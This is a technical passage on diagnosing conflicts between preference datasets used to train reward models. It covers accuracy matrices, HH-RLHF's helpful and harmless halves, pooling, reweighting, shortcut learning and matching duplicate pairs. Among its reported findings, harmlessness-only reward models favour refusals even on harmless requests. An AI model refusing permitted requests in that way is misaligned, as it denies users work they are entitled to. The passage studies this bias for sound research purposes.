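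A newer experiment on the same dataset shows more clearly what the two kinds of model learn. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the helpful half, the harmless half or both. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. They tested the models on public benchmarks, which divide helpful and harmless behaviour more finely than HH-RLHF's own test set does. The table shows average accuracies on five of these tests.

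| Test | Preferred response | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval Easy | the stronger model's answer | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | the stronger model's answer | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| XSTest, should refuse | a refusal | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | an answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | the one that follows the instruction | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

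XSTest contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The models trained only on harmlessness favoured the refusal almost every time in both groups. They had learned to reward refusals largely regardless of whether the request was dangerous. They would average 52% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, and a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that they had learned nothing relevant.

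In LLMBar Neighbor, the rejected response looks good but answers a similar but different instruction. The harmlessness-only models do much better here than the helpfulness-only ones, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. The harmlessness-only models may instead just score the more eager-looking answer lower, which would make them right when that answer is a decoy and wrong when it is the better one. This explanation fits the results on both LLMBar and AlpacaEval.

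Several other tests in the experiment ask the model to pick the best of more than two responses, so chance is below 50%. For example, the helpfulness-only models' score of 27.7% on a factuality test is not a reversal.

All three experiments use HH-RLHF. They are good evidence that its harmless half conflicts with general-purpose data, but weaker evidence that safety datasets always do.

### Partial transfer between general-purpose sources

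Without the harmless half, Zeng and colleagues' matrix has 12 cross-source cells, and none is clearly below chance. The OASST1 model has the highest normalised value, 0.94, on WebGPT, where it scores 66.3% against 67.4% for WebGPT's own model. The WebGPT model has the lowest, −0.11, on Summarize, where it scores 49.1%, with a 95% interval of about 47.5% to 50.7% that includes chance. The Summarize model scores 60.4% on WebGPT, a normalised value of 0.60, so two sources can look compatible in one direction and unrelated in the other. The low value on Summarize is also imprecise, because even that source's own model reaches only 58.4%.

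Two matrices from 2026 cover datasets that developers still use. The first, in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, includes all of HH-RLHF, an 80,000-pair release of the Skywork pool, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. These are the results for its ordinary Bradley-Terry models:

| Trained on | HH-RLHF | Skywork | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 72.2 | 74.0 | 71.1 |
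| Skywork | 61.9 | 92.6 | 71.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 |

Every cell is above 50%, but the three sources differ greatly in difficulty. The model trained on HH-RLHF is more accurate on Skywork than on HH-RLHF, but its normalised transfer to Skywork is only 0.56 because Skywork's own model reaches 92.6% there. The weakest transfer is from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF, at 0.36.

The second matrix separates out the helpful half of HH-RLHF. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* mainly studies reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but it also reports comparison models trained on the datasets' own labels. Its third source, HelpSteer3, contains graded preferences from several human annotators. In each cell, the first figure is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second for Qwen3-8B, both averaged over three seeds.

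| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

The normalised transfers range from 0.48 to 0.86 for Llama and from 0.39 to 0.92 for Qwen. Values like these are not unusual for two general-purpose sources.

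Comparing the two matrices also suggests that UltraFeedback transferred poorly to HH-RLHF largely because of the harmless half. The UltraFeedback models score 63% to 65% on the helpful half and 58.1% on the whole dataset. If the two halves are the same size, accuracy on the harmless half would be about 52%. This estimate is rough because the training settings differ between the papers.

Transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful is the weakest with both base models, and several differences between the datasets could explain this. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's prompts are also longer, its annotation procedure is different, and it has 17,708 training pairs to Anthropic Helpful's 115,396. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* warns that these differences occur together, so its results cannot isolate a cause.

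The same experiment includes three harmlessness datasets: the harmless half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL, which is labelled by responsible-AI criteria. Across all 24 cross-source cells, a model trained on another source's labels is on average 5.2 points less accurate than the test source's own model. The gap averages 8.4 points in the 12 cells in the table above, so it averages about 2 points in the 12 harmlessness cells. The three safety datasets seem to agree fairly well, although the gap would also be small if the own-source models were not very accurate. The experiment did not test helpfulness models on harmlessness datasets or vice versa, so it could not have shown the reversal that Bai and colleagues found.

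Poor coverage is another possible cause of low accuracy in a cell. In their one-column test on UltraFeedback, Pukdee and colleagues also measured the size of each model's score gaps and what they call connectivity, which is how well the model's training comparisons covered those in the test set. Connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that the score gaps did not.

### The cost of pooling

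A pooled model has seen every source in training, so any loss is more likely to come from interference between sources than from missing coverage. In the matrix from the earlier version of Zeng and colleagues' paper, the pooled model averages 60.1% and the five own-source models average 65.3%. The pooled model loses 14.6 points on the harmless half and 9.6 on the helpful half, but only 1.2 on WebGPT and 0.3 or less on each of the other two sources. The harmless and helpful halves, which reverse each other, account for 93% of the total loss.

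Bai and colleagues found the same contrast. When they mixed HH-RLHF with data on the quality of summaries, large reward models did as well on both as models trained on each separately. They considered the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness relatively unusual. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The later version of Zeng and colleagues' paper covers four base models. The averages below come from its accuracies for each source. The last two columns give calibration error.

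| Base model | Own-source models | Pooled model | Change | Change on harmless half | Error, own-source | Error, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5 | 62.6 | −2.9 | −4.5 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4 | 64.0 | −1.4 | −4.1 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 69.4 | 70.1 | +0.7 | −2.1 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 70.9 | 70.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

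Some of the paper's own averages differ slightly from these. It reports 62.4% for the pooled Pythia-1.4B, and 66.1%, 69.3% and 71.5% for the own-source models on the three larger bases. The difference matters for LLaMa2-13B, where pooling lowers average accuracy by 0.6 points according to the printed averages, but not at all according to the accuracies for individual sources.

The average also overstates how well pooling works for the two larger models. Both gain 4.9 points of accuracy on WebGPT, the smallest source, which offsets their losses on other sources. Pooling still lowers accuracy on the harmless half at every model size, but the loss shrinks steadily from 4.5 points to 0.9 as the models get larger.

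Calibration does not improve in the same way. The pooled model has a higher calibration error than the own-source models at every size, and with LLaMa2-13B the error is about twice as high. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both halves of HH-RLHF were slightly under-confident, while those trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated. Tanwar and Atanasova's pooled models likewise gave scores closer to zero, even on pairs they got right. Opposite labels also push scores toward zero in the cleaning-products example.

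Training settings matter as much as model size. The pooled Pythia-1.4B loses 14.6 points on the harmless half in the earlier version of the paper and 4.5 in the later one. For the later version, Zeng and colleagues raised the number of training pairs per source to 40,000 and cut the learning rate to a fiftieth of its earlier value. A large pooling loss may therefore come more from how the developer trained the model than from the sources, so it is worth trying a few learning rates before blaming the data.

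Averaging the separate models' scores gave only 54.9% with Pythia-1.4B.

### Reweighting the sources

Zeng and colleagues' own remedy, called MORE, keeps a single reward model but changes how much each source counts. Every training batch contains pairs from all the sources. For each source i, the method computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss at the model's final scoring layer, which shows how that source alone would change the layer's weights. It then chooses the source weights λᵢ, none negative and all adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

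λ = argmin ‖Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ‖²

Each source's loss is multiplied by its λᵢ before the model updates. If two sources have gradients of lengths 3 and 1 that point in exactly opposite directions, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the weighted gradients cancel out. The source with the larger gradient therefore can't dominate the update.

In the earlier version of the paper, MORE raised accuracy on the harmless half from 52.6% to 61.9%, and the average from 60.1% to 62.4%. With the later settings, most of that advantage disappears. MORE beats ordinary pooling by 0.7 points on Pythia-1.4B and 0.2 on LLaMa2-7B, but is 0.6 points worse on LLaMa2-13B. But its calibration error is lower than ordinary pooling's on all four base models.

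### What pooled models retain

Tanwar and Atanasova measure the effect of pooling with a statistic they call retention. They take all the test items that at least one of the two single-half models gets right, and compute the share that the pooled model also gets right. Retention averages 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

Much of the apparently heavy loss in these figures is not due to pooling. When two models have opposite habits, at least one of them is right on nearly every pair, so retention is close to the pooled model's ordinary accuracy. On the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, for example, retention is 68% and accuracy 64%. Even a model that guessed at random on pairs would have a retention of about 50%. A direct comparison is more informative. Over the 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness-only models average 51% and the pooled models 50%, so pooling barely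 lowers their average.

In the harmlessness tests, the pooled models are less accurate than the harmlessness-only models on requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy drops from 95.8% to 41.6% on a set of dangerous requests and from 88.7% to 31.2% on the Do Not Answer set, but only from 99.0% to 87.0% on offensive requests. The pooled models do better on the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, getting 64% right compared with 6% for the harmlessness-only models.

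To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons. In each single-half model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that half's data. About half of the neurons in the combined set appeared in both models' selections, compared with 30% for random sets of the same size. Switching off these shared neurons in the pooled model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one half changed accuracy by about a point at most.

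They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-half model into the pooled model and checked whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction. A score of 1 means they always did, and −1 means they never did. On harmlessness tests, the score was −0.5, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, which fits the idea that the two goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, the scores were −0.04 for the shared neurons and 0.09 for the random ones, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

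### Model size

Tanwar and Atanasova's results on HH-RLHF's own validation pairs allow another check on whether larger models lose less from pooling. With SmolLM2, the pooled model scores below the average of the two single-half models by 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 shows no such trend, with losses of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from the smallest version to the largest. The pooled version of the largest GPT-2 varied much more across seeds than any other pooled model, so one or two bad runs may explain its large loss.

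Bai and colleagues' experiment covers a much wider range of model sizes. Besides varying the mixture, they multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by factors from 1 to 10. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data in training.

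They suggest that a reward model trained on both halves may first identify the kind of request and then score the responses based on that, and that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. This would explain why pooling does less harm as models get larger, and why A and C can be pooled. It gives no reason to expect the same for A and B, which have opposite labels for the same prompt.

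## Telling a different labelling rule from different prompts and responses

A low cell in the matrix can mean that two sources use different labelling rules, but it can also have other causes. A's model scores only 41% on C, even though A and C have the same instructions. A model may not have been trained on inputs like those in the test source. It may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in its own source but isn't what the annotators were judging.

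Accuracy helps only slightly in telling a different labelling rule from different prompts and responses. A score near 50% could come from unfamiliar inputs, or from a model that agrees with the labels on half the pairs and reverses them on the other half. A score reliably below 50% means that the model learned something that tends to favor the rejected response in the test source. This could be the labelling criterion or a shortcut whose relationship to the labels is reversed there.

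The matrix cannot separate the effects of the labelling rules and the prompts on the reversal between the two halves of HH-RLHF, because both differ. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, annotators for the helpful half had to weigh quality, comprehensiveness and accuracy, while annotators for the harmless half judged only harm and had no guidelines on what counted as harm. Bai and colleagues note that conversations in the helpful half become more desirable as they go on, while those in the harmless half become less desirable.

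### Shortcuts

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They used three datasets that all aim to reward faithful, helpful answers. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, POVID's developers made rejected answers by planting false details in good ones, and RLHF-V's developers had people correct the errors in a model's answers. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

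| Trained on | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

They then trained and tested the models without the images. Accuracy on the training source fell by only 1.2 points on average. Judging whether an answer describes a picture correctly requires the picture, so these models must have relied mostly on patterns in the wording.

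To see whether the ordinary models used the same patterns, Li and colleagues split each cross-source test set by whether the text-only model got the pair right. The ordinary models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. Some of that drop would appear without any shortcut, because the text-only model also tends to get difficult and mislabelled pairs wrong.

Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They gave more weight to training pairs on which the text-only model had a high loss relative to the ordinary one. Average cross-source accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while same-source accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Since the labels stayed the same, a different labelling rule cannot explain the ten-point gain.

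The 47.8% in the table is not reliably below chance, because the standard error on 400 pairs is 2.5 points. But a shortcut could push accuracy well below chance on these datasets. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned only to prefer shorter answers would score roughly 68% on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. Length was not the only shortcut, since the text-only models stayed accurate on test sets balanced for length.

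With ordinary text, a developer can hide the prompt instead of the image. Suppose a version of A's model trained and tested without prompts scores 71% on A and 40% on C. The full model scores 72% and 41%, so it gains almost nothing from reading the prompt. It has probably learned that direct answers win, which is usually true in A and usually false in C.

Accuracy can also fall when the labelling rule is known to be constant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, computed labels from two of UltraFeedback's ratings, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data, then tested on pairs where the ratings favoured different responses. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training ratings were uncorrelated and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation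 in UltraFeedback is 0.63.

### Reweighting to the inputs both sources share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two effects by comparing labels only on inputs that both sources contain. For preference data, an input is a prompt with its two responses. Let P be the source that the model trained on, Q the test source, and S a distribution over their shared inputs. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on input x under P's labelling rule, and R_Q(x) is its expected error under Q's. Then

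error on Q − error on P =
(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term changes only the labelling rule and holds the inputs fixed. The first and last terms hold the rule fixed and change the inputs, the first from P to the shared inputs and the last from the shared inputs to Q.

No one can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the pairs they have. They define S by the density

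s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high only where both sources have many inputs. To get the weights, the developer trains a classifier to predict which source an input came from. If π(x) is the predicted probability of Q, and the two sources contribute equal numbers of pairs, then

weight of a pair from P = π(x)
weight of a pair from Q = 1 − π(x)

A pair from A with a 50% chance of having come from C, according to the classifier, counts fifty times as much as one with a 1% chance. If the sources differ in size, both weights are divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is Q's share of the pairs. The developer should first shuffle the two responses in each pair so that their order doesn't reveal the label to the classifier.

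Accuracy on the shared inputs is the total weight of the pairs the model gets right divided by the total weight of all pairs. The developer computes it once for each source, using that source's held-out labels. The table continues the invented example, with accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Own source | Own source, shared inputs | C, shared inputs | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's | 70 | 69 | 66 | 52 |
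| A's | 72 | 43 | 40 | 41 |

The accuracy of B's model on C rises from 52% to 66% on shared inputs. Input shift accounts for 15 points of its 18-point overall gap, and the labelling rule accounts for the other 3. B and C have different instructions, but the inputs they share are mostly malicious requests, which both sets of instructions require refusing. The result does not cover prompts that only one source contains.

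A's model scores about 40% on C's pairs even on shared inputs, but it scores only 43% on A's own pairs of this kind. These pairs come from A's few prompts in which users state an intention to hurt someone. A's annotators chose the refusal there, but the model still tends to rank the direct answer higher. The labelling rule again accounts for only 3 points of the drop in accuracy, while the move from A's full set of pairs to the shared inputs accounts for 29. If A's model had scored 70% on A's shared pairs and 40% on C's, the 30-point difference would have been strong evidence of a different rule.

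Reweighting also leaves fewer useful pairs. The usual measure of how many is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 of C's 2,000 test pairs have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have 0.01, the effective sample size is about 190. At 40% accuracy, this raises the standard error from 1.1 points to 3.6. The labelling-rule term is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error would be about 5 points. An estimate of 3 points would be indistinguishable from zero, and the developer could easily miss a moderate change of rule.

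A large labelling-rule term can mean that the inputs lack some information. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to the relationship between inputs and labels, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In a preference dataset, the missing information could be a reference answer or an earlier turn that the annotators saw but the developer did not record.

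The classifier also needs features that capture what the annotators responded to. Cai and colleagues tested a method for satellite images that trains a network to produce similar features for old and new data. The method reduced the loss attributed to input shift but increased the loss attributed to the labelling rule, and accuracy on the new images did not improve. Text embeddings can cause the same problem. If a question about mixing cleaners has nearly the same embedding as the same question with a stated plan to poison someone, A and C will seem to label the same inputs in opposite ways.

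### Why reweighting fails without overlap

If the classifier can always tell the sources apart, every weight is close to zero. Reweighting only changes how much the collected labels count, so if B has no malicious prompts, we cannot use reweighting to learn what B's annotators would have chosen on them.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the problem with evenly spaced points on a line. The training source contains every second point, all labelled 0, and the test source contains the points in between, all labelled 1. The sources share no points, so a single rule could have produced both sets of labels. Yet the best threshold for the training source is wrong on almost all of the test source. Ben-David and colleagues add that real samples often have no points in common either, because the possible inputs far outnumber those collected.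 Two preference datasets rarely contain exactly the same pair, so any comparison of their rules has to assume that similar pairs would receive similar labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on reward models. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They varied how often an annotator's objective matched the kind of prompt. At 100%, as in the original dataset, all labels on requests for help follow the helpfulness objective and all labels on provocations follow the harmlessness objective. At 50%, the objective is unrelated to the kind of prompt.

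All the models received the objective as an input, so they did not have to infer which criterion applied. The first added it to the text's embedding. The second had a separate scoring layer for each objective. The third also had a penalty for internal features that revealed the objective, and so the kind of prompt. The table shows their percentage accuracy on pairs where the objective did not match the prompt.

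| Match in training | Objective as input | Separate scoring layers | Layers and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The two more elaborate designs do better than the simple one only when the training data contain some mismatched pairs. When a tenth of the pairs are mismatched, the third model's result is about halfway between its worst and its best. The exact figures depend on how good the synthetic labels are, but they suggest that a developer should collect a few hundred labels on unusual combinations before trying a more complicated model.

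### Asking whether one model can fit both sources

A different check is to train one model on both sources and see how much accuracy it loses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the joint error of two sources P and Q as

λ = min over h of [error of h on P + error of h on Q]

where h ranges over all the models that the developer's architecture can represent. They prove that, apart from a term for sampling error,

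error on Q ≤ error on P + D + λ

D is the largest difference between the sources in how often any two models of this class disagree. It depends only on the inputs, and the developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the sources apart.

The bound is of little use with noisy preference labels. A's model has an error of 0.59 on C, and λ for these two sources is also about 0.59, so the inequality would hold even if the other terms were zero. Most of λ is error that a separate model for each source would also make. Subtracting it leaves the extra error from sharing a model. The two-source rows of the invented matrix give these figures, in percentage points.

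| Sources | Joint error | Errors of separate models | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 30 + 32 = 62 | 28 + 30 = 58 | 4 |
| A and C | 28 + 31 = 59 | 28 + 31 = 59 | 0 |
| B and C | 30 + 31 = 61 | 30 + 31 = 61 | 0 |

Only the pair A and B has an excess, and these are the two sources with opposite labels on similar questions. The pair A and C has no excess, despite the 41% in its cell.

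But the excess can be zero even when the rules differ. B and C have different instructions, and a shared model fits them because C has hardly any prompts on which those instructions would lead to different labels. In general, if the inputs do not overlap, a flexible model can use the prompt to tell the sources apart and learn a separate rule for each.

A large excess does not prove a conflict either. For the points on a line, the joint error of a threshold is almost 1, although a more flexible classifier would make no errors. A trained model also gives only an upper estimate of λ, because training may not find the best solution. The test is therefore worth repeating with a larger base model.

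### Counting disagreements on the same unlabelled pairs

The cells of a matrix row differ in both inputs and labels. A developer can remove the difference in inputs by running two reward models on the same pairs and counting how often they prefer different responses:

disagreement = share of pairs on which the two score gaps have opposite signs

Ben-David and colleagues' paper on impossibility theorems describes a similar measure from Mansour and colleagues, the disagreement between the best classifiers for the two sources. Measuring this disagreement requires no labels, so the pairs can come from anywhere, including the prompts that the final language model will face. The figure for A and B is already available. Exactly one of the two models was right on 400 of B's 2,000 test pairs, so they disagreed on 20%.

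The disagreement rate between a model trained on A and one trained on B needs a baseline, because models that follow the same rule can still disagree. If two such models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. Models with the same base usually make many of the same errors, so they disagree less than that. Training two models on separate halves of one source gives a realistic baseline. If the models trained on B's halves disagree on 14% of pairs, and the A and B models disagree on 20%, the difference between the sources has to account for only the other 6 points.

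*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports how often two reward models ranked pairs of responses in the same order, using responses from a language model that had not been optimised for any of the objectives. On HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward model agreed on 26.0% of pairs, where unrelated scores would give 50%, so the two models usually disagreed even on identical inputs. Two reward models for summaries, one of them for faithfulness, agreed on 43.8% of pairs, yet optimising for different mixtures of the two produced very similar summaries. These reward models may have been disagreeing mainly on close calls, so it helps to check the size of the score gaps as well as their signs.

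Disagreement also does not always predict what happens in later training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares conflict measured before training with whether a language model could improve on both objectives at once. The measurements predicted the outcome for HelpSteer, but not for the UltraFeedback objectives whose scores were highly correlated. One suggested reason is that UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings depend more on length than HelpSteer's human ratings do.

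The largest disagreements are worth reading individually. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and select the pairs with the highest value of

|[s₁(y) − s₁(y′)] − [s₂(y) − s₂(y′)]|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' scores for a response. They compared ten reward models and selected ten pairs for every two models, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. The best reward model agreed with it on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. Such pairs cannot show how common disagreement is, because they are the most extreme cases. The judge also has a criterion of its own, so its verdicts cannot show that either source's labels are mistaken.

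Testing the models on the same pairs removes the difference in test inputs but not in training inputs. A's and C's models differ on malicious requests because A's training data contains so few of them.

### Labelling one sample under both instructions

The most direct test is to collect new labels. The developer samples pairs from both sources and randomly assigns each annotator to one source's instructions or the other's. At least two people label every pair under each set of instructions. No annotator should see both sets or know where a pair came from, since either could make them exaggerate the contrast. Both groups label the same pairs and no reward model is involved, so unfamiliar prompts and learned shortcuts cannot affect the result.

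Some opposite labels will still be noise, but the repeated labels make it possible to subtract them. For a given pair, let a be the probability that an annotator using A's instructions picks the first response, and b the same probability under B's. One annotator from each group will disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two from A's group will disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two from B's with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

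excess disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)²

This is zero whenever the two rules are the same, however noisy the labels are.

Suppose that A's and B's instructions conflict on a tenth of 500 sampled pairs, and that annotators depart from their instructions 10% of the time. People with the same instructions disagree on 18% of pairs. People with different instructions disagree on 82% of the conflicting pairs and 18% of the rest, or 24.4% overall. This difference of 6.4 points has a standard error of about 1.3 points if two people label each pair under each set of instructions, which takes 2,000 labels. The developer should also calculate the difference for each topic and sample more heavily where the reward models disagree.

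Some datasets already label the same responses under two rules. Annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023) ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also has a separate preference label for each. Anyone can count how often the two labels on a pair differ without adjusting for different prompts.

The new annotators may not behave like the original ones, who may have had different training, come from another country or received feedback as they worked. Vague instructions make this worse, because two teams that ask annotators for the more harmful response without defining harm could easily collect different labels. The developer should also compare the new labels with the original ones on the same pairs. If A's and B's instructions produce the same labels now but the original labels differ, the difference comes from something other than the written instructions,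 such as who the annotators were or how the labels were recorded. Sources that contain matched pairs already provide some double labels from the original annotators.

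## Finding near-identical pairs with opposite labels

When two sources contain the same comparison, a developer can compare their labels without training a reward model. Opposite labels on a matched pair are a label conflict, whatever the cause. The overlapping pairs the developer removed from the training sets while building the accuracy matrix are a good place to start. Exact matches are easy to find and rarely wrong, while near matches are more numerous but need checking by hand.

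### Exact matches

The search for exact matches between A and B has five steps.

1. Normalise the text of every prompt and response. Convert it to one Unicode form, collapse repeated spaces and line breaks, and strip the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Leave numbers, negations and capital letters alone, since they can change the meaning.
2. Sort the two responses alphabetically and join them to the prompt to form a key. The prompt here is the whole conversation up to the responses.
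3. Record the label as 1 if the alphabetically first response won and 0 if the other one did.
4. If several records in one source share a key, keep one at random. Note how often their labels differ, because this measures disagreement within the source.
5. Look up each of A's keys in B. Every shared key is a matched pair, and it is a conflict if one source has 1 and the other has 0.

Most datasets list the preferred response first. Without sorting, A's record of the cleaning-products pair would begin with the direct answer and B's with the refusal. A search for duplicates would then miss the match. Sorting the responses alphabetically puts "Bleach and ammonia" before "I can't discuss" in both records. A preferred the first response, so its label is 1, and B preferred the second, so its label is 0.

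Each HH-RLHF record consists of two full conversations, so the developer also has to find where they diverge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) excluded 310 of the dataset's 160,800 training records from its training runs because the earlier turns did not match. Normalising can also make a record's two responses identical, in which case the developer should drop the record. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* guidelines class such comparisons as unmarkable, giving "apple" and "apple." as an example.

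### Near matches

To find pairs that differ by a few words, the developer embeds every prompt and every response separately, then retrieves the 20 or so prompts in B closest to each prompt in A. Both responses have to match too. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses in A's record, b⁺ and b⁻ are those in B's, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, then

parallel = min(sim(a⁺, b⁺), sim(a⁻, b⁻))
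crossed = min(sim(a⁺, b⁻), sim(a⁻, b⁺))

The two records match if their prompts are similar enough and the larger of parallel and crossed exceeds a threshold. The labels agree if parallel is larger and conflict if crossed is larger. Taking the minimum of the two response similarities prevents one very close match from making up for a poor one.

When a record's two responses resemble each other, the parallel and crossed values can be too close to show whether the labels agree (for example, 0.91 and 0.90). The developer should discard matches whose values differ by less than some margin, such as 0.05. Otherwise, about half of the unclear cases will count as conflicts. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, so this rule will discard more matches from HH-RLHF.

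The threshold should come from a hand-checked sample, because similarity values mean different things in different embedding models. The developer sorts candidate matches into similarity bands and samples from each. A reader then decides whether one set of instructions would require the same label for both records in a match. The reader should not see the existing labels, since that may make them quicker to reject matches whose labels disagree. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which, say, 95% of the matches are genuine. Fifty matches per band are too few, since 48 genuine matches out of 50 give an interval of about 87% to 99%. Two hundred in the bands near the threshold would be better.

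### False conflicts

Swapped response order does the most damage, because it turns every agreement into a conflict. *PKU-SafeRLHF*'s notation for harmlessness data calls the more harmful response the "winning" one, because the data train a model to predict harm. A script that treated the winner as the preferred response would reverse every harmlessness label. If two sources disagree on nearly all their exact matches, the developer should suspect that one source's order is swapped.

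A small change to a prompt can reverse the right answer. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ by one word, but the first combination is usually fine and the second can cause serious bleeding. A simple check is to find every matched pair where a number, name or negation appears in only one of the two prompts, and to read those pairs.

Similar prompts with unrelated responses also produce false conflicts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether preferred responses were safe. The model rated 82.2% of them unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF but only 6.6% in HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators picked the safer of two responses, and often both were harmful. A mildly harmful answer could beat a worse one in PKU-SafeRLHF and lose to a refusal in HH-RLHF. These labels would be consistent, since both fit a ranking of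 refusal first, mildly harmful answer second and worse answer last. Matching on the prompt and one response would wrongly count them as a conflict.

One dataset can also be a relabelled copy of another. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) took about 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and replaced the human labels with those of two reward models trained on the full dataset. A search would find thousands of exact matches between the copy and the original, but the conflicts would only measure how well the reward models imitate the annotators. Independently built sources rarely share so many pairs, so a large overlap is a reason to check each dataset's origin.

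False matches change the measured disagreement in a predictable way. If a share f of the matches are false, and the labels differ on a share d of the genuine matches and e of the false ones, then

measured disagreement = (1 − f) × d + f × e

When f is 5%, d is 18% and e is 50%, the result is 19.6%, close to the true rate. When false matches are common and tend to reverse the right answer, the result can be useless.

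### Counting disagreements between A, B and C

Suppose that the search finds 1,000 matched pairs between A and B, and another 1,000 between A and C.

| Sources | Matched pairs | Opposite labels | Disagreement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 21.4% to 26.6% |
| A and C | 1,000 | 580 | 58% | 54.9% to 61.1% |

The result for A and C is suspicious because they have the same instructions. Two annotators who follow the same labelling rule disagree at most half the time, since 2a(1 − a) from the relabelling test never exceeds 0.5, but the interval for A and C is entirely above 0.5. Either the labelling rules differ despite the shared instructions, the labels are recorded wrongly, or many of the matches are false.

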